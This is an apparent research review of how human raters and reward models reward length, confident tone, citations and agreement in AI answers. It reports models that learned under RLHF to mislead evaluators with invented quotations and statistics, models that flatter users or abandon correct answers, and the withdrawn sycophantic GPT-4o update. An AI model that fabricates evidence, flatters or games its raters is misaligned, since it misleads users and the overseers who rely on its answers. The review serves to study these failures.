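Raters seem to be partly right to prefer longer answers. That preference was probably more justified for PRISM's 57-word answers than it would be for an answer of several hundred words to a simple question. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in length would give a cleaner estimate of length's effect, and also let researchers compare human raters with reward models.

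### Does the weight on length depend on motivation and ability?

None of these studies tests the prediction that less motivated or less able raters rely more on length. The researchers did not vary raters' time or stake in the answer, or measure what raters knew about the subject. PRISM and Arena also ask people to judge replies to their own prompts, so neither dataset shows how contractors would rate replies in a stranger's conversation.

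A few results bear indirectly on the prediction that careful readers give length less weight. PRISM participants said beforehand how important factual and informative answers were to them. Those who gave this a higher priority might have read more carefully, but they did not give length detectably less weight (a difference of −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.36). This is weak evidence against the prediction, because nearly everyone said that factual answers were important, and saying so takes no effort. The weight on length also varied about as much between one participant's conversations as it did between participants. Tiredness or a change of topic could produce such variation within a participant.

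The pattern in the Arena votes is closer to the prediction. Fradkin and colleagues scored prompts by how much their winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. On prompts one standard deviation higher on this score, the weight on length rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and the penalty for inaccuracy fell by 42%. On those prompts, a standard deviation of length counted more than three times as much as a rise in accuracy score from 7 to 10, compared with 1.3 times on an average prompt.

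Votes would follow this pattern if people relied on length when accuracy was hard to check. However, the rise in the weight on length is partly a result of the method, because the researchers derived the score from the style of winning answers. The fall in the penalty for inaccuracy is more informative, but it may also occur because people who ask for a party plan or a short story care less about factual errors, however easy they are to find.

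Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of the same votes can't show whether the users who care least about accuracy also reward length most, because they modeled a user's taste for length as unrelated to the weight that user gives accuracy. They estimate that 16% of users give no weight to judged accuracy, although the data fit about as well if a smaller group mildly prefers inaccurate answers.

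## Do confident tone, technical wording and citations lead raters to miss errors?

A confident tone, a technical term or a citation can make an answer seem reliable without improving it, and a rater who trusts the answer for that reason may stop looking for mistakes. In an early experiment on AI answers, people overlooked more factual errors when the answers were assertive, but technical wording made little difference to how many they noticed. Citations raised trust even when they had nothing to do with the answer, although probably not among people who looked at the sources.

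### How people respond to confidence

Psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated each stock's chance of rising. One adviser's estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other was overconfident and gave estimates that were too extreme. Both advisers judged the same number of stocks correctly, but two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

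It is unclear whether thoughtful raters are less likely to be misled by a confident tone. In the third experiment, students with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking more, seemed to favor the overconfident adviser more. We would expect the reverse if confidence were simply a shortcut for people who don't think much. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found nearly the opposite of the third experiment. Reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain.

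Confident people lose credibility when others see them make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which errors hurt confident witnesses more than hesitant ones. In the first, described in Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students read a courtroom transcript. A witness who was absolutely sure seemed more credible than one who admitted doubt. But if the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, the confident witness seemed less credible than the doubtful one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they learn how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy.

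People can penalize misplaced confidence only if they learn of the mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this in *Cheap talk and credibility*. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from five photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and either right every time or wrong every time.

Participants who learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right rated the confident but wrong adviser least credible (2.4 on a five-point scale, against 3.0 for the unsure and wrong one). Participants who got no feedback rated the confident adviser as more credible than the unsure one (3.5 against 3.2) and followed the confident advice more closely, whether or not it was correct. On average, they moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to an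 unsure one's. Someone who guessed 150 pounds and heard 170 would move to about 169 with a confident adviser and 162 with an unsure one.

A third group could trade a ticket from the prize lottery for feedback. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. An adviser's confidence made people less likely to check the advice as well as more likely to follow it.

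Rating AI answers is most like this third condition. Raters can look up a claim, but this takes time, and a confident answer seems to need checking less. They seldom learn later that they missed an error. If they don't know which model wrote an answer, they also learn little from an error they catch about how far to trust the next confident answer. However, the witness experiments suggest that a mistake raters notice should hurt the answer containing it more if that answer is confident than if it is hedged.

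### Assertive answers from language models

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, were among the first to test whether tone sways people who rate AI answers. In their first experiment, crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less, perhaps because the quality raters hadn't noticed them.

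The researchers also included pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions. This was a mistake, because an answer doesn't become less accurate when it is matched with the wrong question, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have lowered their rating of its facts, which is the halo effect that Elangovan and colleagues warn about.

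In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied tone directly by giving five models hidden instructions to answer assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. In other versions, they told the models to use technical language or simple language suited to a child. The models produced 1,500 answers, including baseline answers written without any of these instructions. One group of workers rated quality, a second looked for errors and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

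The instructions could also change how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out the model's refusals.

| Version of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
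| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did for all three tones. The gap was widest for the assertive answers, with fewer than a tenth as many errors reported, and narrowest for the cautious ones, with more than half as many. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers and the fewest in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported the reverse.

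The exact rates are less certain than they look. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five versions, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. About four workers judged each answer and the majority verdict counted, so an error that only one worker spotted was usually recorded as missed. These limitations don't explain why workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, even though the researchers found no sign that the assertive answers were more accurate.

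Workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look anything up. The experiment did not compare these workers with experts or with people who had more time, so it did not test the prediction that confidence matters most to raters who can't check a claim.

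Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), but this may be because an answer's quality affected how assertive people thought it was. When the researchers varied the tone, instructions to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly, and cautious answers scored lowest.

Raters may have had good reason to dislike the cautious answers. In one example, a model instructed to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about making sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The instruction had changed the content as well as the tone, so these were not true counterfactual pairs. The results on factual errors avoid part of this problem, because tone doesn't change whether a claim is false. But the cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

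These results therefore support the prediction that a confident tone leads raters to miss errors. The evidence that raters prefer confidence for its own sake is weaker. The models were also from 2023 and had been instructed to hedge everything. If a current model hedged mainly where it was likely to be wrong, raters would be right to treat its hedges as a sign of error, and would be mistaken only if they penalized them more than the risk of error justified.

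### Does technical wording help or hurt?

Technical wording sounds expert but is harder to read, so persuasion research predicted that it could make answers either more or less convincing. Neither effect appeared in the crowdworkers' judgments of fact, as they reported factual errors in 4.4% of the technical answers and 5.1% of the simple ones. The researchers found errors in 18.6% of the technical answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, but with about 60 answers in each group, that is a difference of only about four answers.

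Technical wording had a correlation of 0.53 with overall quality ratings, and the instruction to use it raised those ratings slightly. But people also rated the simpler answers as less assertive, so some of the apparent benefit may come from a more confident tone. Adults may also dislike answers that address them like children, even if those answers are easy to read. Hosking and colleagues didn't ask raters how hard each answer was to read or how expert it seemed, so the two predicted effects may have canceled out, or both may have been weak.

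Complex language may make repetition harder to notice, perhaps because readers are occupied with the long words. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the technical answers and 5.1% of the baseline ones, but workers reported it in 3.2% of both. The researchers' figures correspond to only about nine technical answers and three baseline ones, so the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

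### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Confidence and technical wording are features of style, but a model can also make a wrong answer more believable by giving reasons for it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 participants. Each person rated how true 20 headlines or trivia statements were, saw a verdict from GPT-3 and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation.

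On a five-point scale, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they resist intuitive but wrong answers, were not significantly harder to mislead. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more susceptible to deceptive explanations, although nobody tested their knowledge.

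Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. If people already leaned toward the truth, their ratings had more room to move away from it than toward it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that deception is more persuasive. One example also raises some doubt about the materials. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

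Participants believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. This suggests that the explanations persuaded them partly through their content. An explanation with invented facts can mislead careful readers as well as hasty ones, because a logical argument from false premises still looks sound.

Training on human approval can make this problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after such training. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

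| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted approval from people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of Arena users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests, to imitate human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, though the models barely improved at the tasks. Lower effort does not explain the higher approval. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. These evaluators had a reason to be accurate but limited ability to check, and persuasion research predicts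 that people in this position will rely on cues.

But training changed much more than superficial cues. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. One model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed with its answer because of the "statement and statistics". Wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests evaluators wrote. The rise in accepted errors shows how badly time-limited judgments can go wrong, but it can't be attributed to tone or wording alone.

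### Real, irrelevant and mismatched citations

A citation gives raters a way to check a claim, but they may trust the claim just because the citation is there. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got the top search results for the answer as citations, and others got random links from other people's questions.

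People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, which counts against the idea that raters simply reward a larger number. The analysis treated about 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than the statistics suggest.

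Participants could see a link's address by holding the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. When they checked random citations, their trust in the answer did not differ significantly from their trust in answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). This fits the prediction that the benefit of an irrelevant citation disappears once someone looks at it. But participants chose when to check, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

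About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Some may have found an irrelevant link and then distrusted the rest, which would help explain why random citations earned less trust overall even though people checked few of them. This would resemble the witness experiments, in which one visible error undid the benefit of confidence.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a larger set of ordinary votes, in which users compared answers from models that search the web. Users preferred answers with more cited sources (a Bradley–Terry coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, an LLM also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). For two otherwise equal answers, one extra unit of either kind corresponds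 to about a 57% chance of winning.

These users appear to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, but nobody assigned the citations at random. An answer that makes many claims is likely to have more citations of both kinds, so users might have liked the additional claims instead. Users also seem to have cared somewhat about where information came from, since citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer votes. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not current enough for news.

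Experts show a different pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analyzes 12,249 choices between answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. With length and content held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the diversity of the sources raised it by 1.8 points. Diversity is calculated as

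diversity = −Σ pi log2 pi

where pi is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. Citing each of those papers twice doubles the number of citations but leaves diversity at 2. The penalty for extra citations therefore applies largely to citing the same sources again, and these experts may still have welcomed additional sources. That makes the conflict with the Search Arena votes smaller than it first appears.

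A smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators included answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. A one-standard-deviation increase in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The annotators evidently paid attention to the references, but they could have spotted a mismatch without opening any source, so they may not have checked whether the sources supported the claims.

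The main part of the prediction about citations held, since even random links raised trust. The evidence that checking the sources removes this effect is weaker. The experts could open the sources, but they also knew the subject and rated different answers from those the Search Arena users saw. Showing the same experts the same answers with and without working links would separate the effect of access from that of expertise.

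## Do raters reward agreement and praise?

In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. When people talk to an AI about their own opinions or conflicts, they tend to rate it higher if it takes their side than if it tells them they are wrong. But they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give, and raters judging replies to someone else show no clear preference for flattery.

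### Agreeing, praising and giving in

Sycophancy includes at least three behaviors: agreeing with an opinion the user has stated, praising the user, and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. These don't always occur together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one model to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated the user in about 94% of replies about personal situations and opinions. But after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the mild version answered 45% of questions correctly and the strong version 9%.

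Praise should work mainly by making people like whoever gives it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people readily accept praise that supports a good opinion of themselves, and often like the flatterer more for it. Flattery from a computer can raise people's evaluations even when they know it is insincere. A user who likes the AI may then trust its answer without checking it, as Chaiken's students did with a likable speaker. If so, praise should have little effect on a reader when it is addressed to someone else.

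Agreement is more likely to work through biased thinking, since users tend to look harder for flaws in an answer that contradicts them. Asking them to think more carefully may therefore not reduce this bias. Familiarity could also contribute, because an answer that agrees with the user repeats their claim. This effect is probably small for a claim the user has already considered.

A user who objects to a correct answer already believes it is wrong, so biased thinking should also make them welcome a retraction. However, a model ought to change its answer when the objection is sound. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats giving in as a failure of this ability, in which the model gives the user's unsupported assertion too much weight. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, models sided more often with the source. Raters who don't know the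 right answer also can't easily tell a needless retraction from an honest correction. It is still unclear how much raters reward giving in, because the rating studies described below mostly concern agreement and praise.

### What preference data rewards

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers then looked for a possible cause in human preference data.

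They took 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αi φi)

Here φi is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal, and αi is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out data. A large reward model trained on the same dataset reached about 72%, so the features captured most of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

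No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, close to the effect of one unit of length on Arena votes. Crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness.

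This result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem, because the feature covers matching a user's preferences as well as their beliefs. Raters are right to reward a reply that gives a vegetarian user vegetarian recipes, or one that agrees with a user who is correct.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using 266 misconceptions that a user might state. For each one, they prepared a correction that explained the mistake and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared the two answers without internet access.

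The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction to the agreeable answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, and on the hardest it scored the agreeable answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeable answer higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

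The raters were judging answers to other people's misconceptions, so they had no opinion to defend (unless they shared the mistake) and nobody was flattering them. Their errors are therefore better evidence that convincing reasons mislead people who can't check the facts than that raters like agreement. A user who believed the misconception might have chosen the agreeable answer more often.

### How users rate an AI that takes their side

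In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people in that user's position. In two experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

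The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on seven-point scales, when the AI took their side.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
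| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People who got a reply that took their side were also less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict: 50% did, compared with 75% of those who got a reply that didn't take their side.

A friendly tone does not explain the higher ratings. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and this had no significant effect on its rated quality. Participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another study in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased. Biased thinking would produce this pattern, because people who are convinced they are right see agreement as good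 judgment.

Feelings seem to matter too. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 participants. When people chose among several response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. That reason is closer to liking than to a biased assessment of the arguments.

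The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared an AI that approved of the participant with one that disapproved, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism more than an attraction to agreement. The comparison is also less clear for real conflicts. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had at least judged the poster to be wrong. In the third experiment, which used real ones, the critical AI was told to disapprove whatever the participant had done, so some participants may have marked it down for being unfair.

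### Does extra agreement earn higher ratings?

Naveed and Fain included the missing comparison, an ordinary assistant. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no instructions about its manner, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic.

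On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-focused version lower than the ordinary one for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on questions where a neutral model would agree 50% of the time, so its users may already have had as much agreement as they wanted. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its opinions, so people may have disliked how it disagreed.

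Extra sycophancy lowered participants' ratings of an AI in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The 1,500 participants made decisions in areas such as investing, forecasting and charitable giving, often after talking to an AI. The ordinary AI raised 63% more arguments for the option a participant was leaning toward than against it. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again (p < 0.10).

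The effect on judgment also looks different in this experiment. Participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary AI than participants who made the same decisions without an AI. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the AI to push participants further apart. The sycophantic version reduced this convergence but did not reverse it. A biased adviser can still supply useful facts, and people can correct for the bias if they expect it.

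These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues if people dislike being contradicted but want only limited agreement. Ratings would then rise as an AI moves from opposing the user to mildly supporting them, and level off or fall as its support grows stronger. The subject probably matters too, since someone deciding how to invest wants useful information, while someone describing a fight with a sister may mostly want support.

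### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the company had seen that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

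User feedback contributed to the problem both in training and in the decision to release the update. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. Its pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

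An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the flattering answer is 0.14 points behind (0.8 × −0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5). If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points, and training begins to favor it.

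In its early assessment of its own mistake, OpenAI does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each of those changes had looked beneficial when tested alone. The assessment is still unusual evidence, because OpenAI could see both the feedback and the model trained on it.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may not be enough, because people can keep returning to an AI that isn't good for them. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real social interactions.

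### Does it matter whose opinion it is?

Outside raters, by contrast, seem to have no preference for sycophancy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), paid raters compared pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in sycophancy, and they chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

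But with only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The result rules out a strong preference for flattery, but not a 6-point shift like the largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression. The average could also be 50% because raters who dislike modern art favored the agreeable answer and the others rejected it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. It used an LLM judge to score how far answers in three datasets supported the user's claim, and to assess whether the claim was valid. The datasets were Arena votes, HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers played the role of the user, and Community Alignment, which has choices by annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable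 answer than the less agreeable one.

| Conversations | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Overall, the crowdworkers rewarded agreement about as much as Arena's users did, but much of their preference was for agreement with correct claims. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Arena's voters strongly favored the more agreeable answer, while the crowdworkers barely favored it. Higher stakes also increased the preference for agreement on Arena but reduced it among the crowdworkers. We would expect this pattern if Arena's voters were defending their own conduct, since the crowdworkers were only playing the part of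 users and had no real conflict of their own.

Other differences between the datasets could explain the gap. Their prompts come from different people. The two answers in an Arena vote also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have been better written too. Some categories may be small, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons.

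The rating format could also explain part of the difference between the experiments. Cheng and colleagues' participants each rated only one adviser, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters saw both versions side by side, where flattery is easier to notice. A fair test would have the person who holds an opinion and a stranger who doesn't share it rate the same pair of answers.

Participants who imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict favored the supportive reply at least as much as people discussing their own. This suggests that taking someone else's perspective can produce some of the same bias as being personally involved. Developers who tell contractors to judge an answer as if they had written the prompt may therefore reintroduce some of the bias that outside raters would otherwise avoid. It might be safer to ask contractors whether the answer would serve the user well, though none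 of these studies tested such an instruction.

Outside raters are less protected against errors that agree with the user's views than against praise of the user. A contractor who shares the user's politics has the same reason to go easy on an argument that supports them, and one who shares the user's misconception won't notice that the answer repeats it. Users know things that contractors can't, such as whether a suggested repair worked or whether the advice fits their family. Their ratings are most useful on questions like these, and least trustworthy when the AI has just told them whether they were in the right.

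## Do reward models copy raters' biases or add to them?

Reward models copy some of raters' preferences, exaggerate others and add a few that raters don't seem to share. For example, people and reward models both favor answers with lists. But when researchers padded answers without adding information, people usually chose the shorter version, while reward models more often scored the longer one higher. Developers train language models on the reward model's scores, so those scores shape the answers more directly than the raters' preferences do.

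### How training amplifies a small preference

Any feature that helps a reward model predict raters' choices can affect its scores. A model can detect length easily and in the same way for every prompt, whereas judging accuracy requires different facts each time. Length may therefore be the easier way to predict raters' choices, even if they care more about accuracy.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, and one answer in five is padded, whatever its quality. As in the earlier example about length, raters prefer the padded version of an equally good answer 60% of the time, so the reward model adds about 0.4 points for padding:

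reward = quality + 0.4 × padded

Here "padded" is 1 for a padded answer and 0 for a concise one. The table shows what the reward model would select.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance that the winner is padded | Average quality of the winner | Average quality with no bonus for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| 16 | 42% | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| 64 | 78% | 3.85 | 3.94 |
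| 256 | 99.5% | 3.92 | 3.98 |

Only padded answers can score above 4. Just 2% of answers are padded, but a set of 64 has a 73% chance of containing at least one. Average quality keeps rising, so a developer who tracked only quality might not notice that padded answers had become dominant. Padding would spread more slowly if the model occasionally wrote answers far better than the rest, because those would still beat padded ones.

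Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much best-of-n selection changes the share of answers with a given feature:

change = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

In this formula, g is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance. With 64 answers, U^(n−1) is about 0.001 for an answer that matches or beats 90% of the others and 0.53 for one that matches or beats 99%. A feature therefore spreads if it is common among the highest scorers.

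Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the idealized case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here β is how strongly training favors high scores. In the padding example, the share of padded answers would rise from 20% to 27% if β were 1, and to 93% if β were 10. Repeated rounds can raise the share further, because each round starts from the answers the previous one made more likely.

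Amplifying a reward model's preferences can also reduce a bias. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

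A reward model may also give a feature a lower average score even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to a tenth, unusually good correction only 1% of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other, so the one lopsided result outweighs the nine mild ones, and the corrections score 0.09 points higher on average.

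### Early evidence on length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that the weight a reward model puts on length can only loosely match the length imbalance in its training data. They trained reward models on three datasets, then used each reward model to train a language model.

| Dataset and source of its labels | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Gain in reward not explained by length |
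|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD (a language model) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

WebGPT had the smallest imbalance toward longer answers of the datasets, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Its raters compared pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, and the reward model predicted only 61.5% of their choices. For most pairs, the model gave both answers similar scores throughout training. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, even where raters had chosen the shorter answer. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy examples, in which the longer answer won, may dominate training.

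The language model's answers to WebGPT questions grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, while the answers that raters had compared averaged 169. The reward model was by then scoring answers longer than most of those it was trained on. Training with a reward based only on length produced a model that beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. However, language models judged these comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers.

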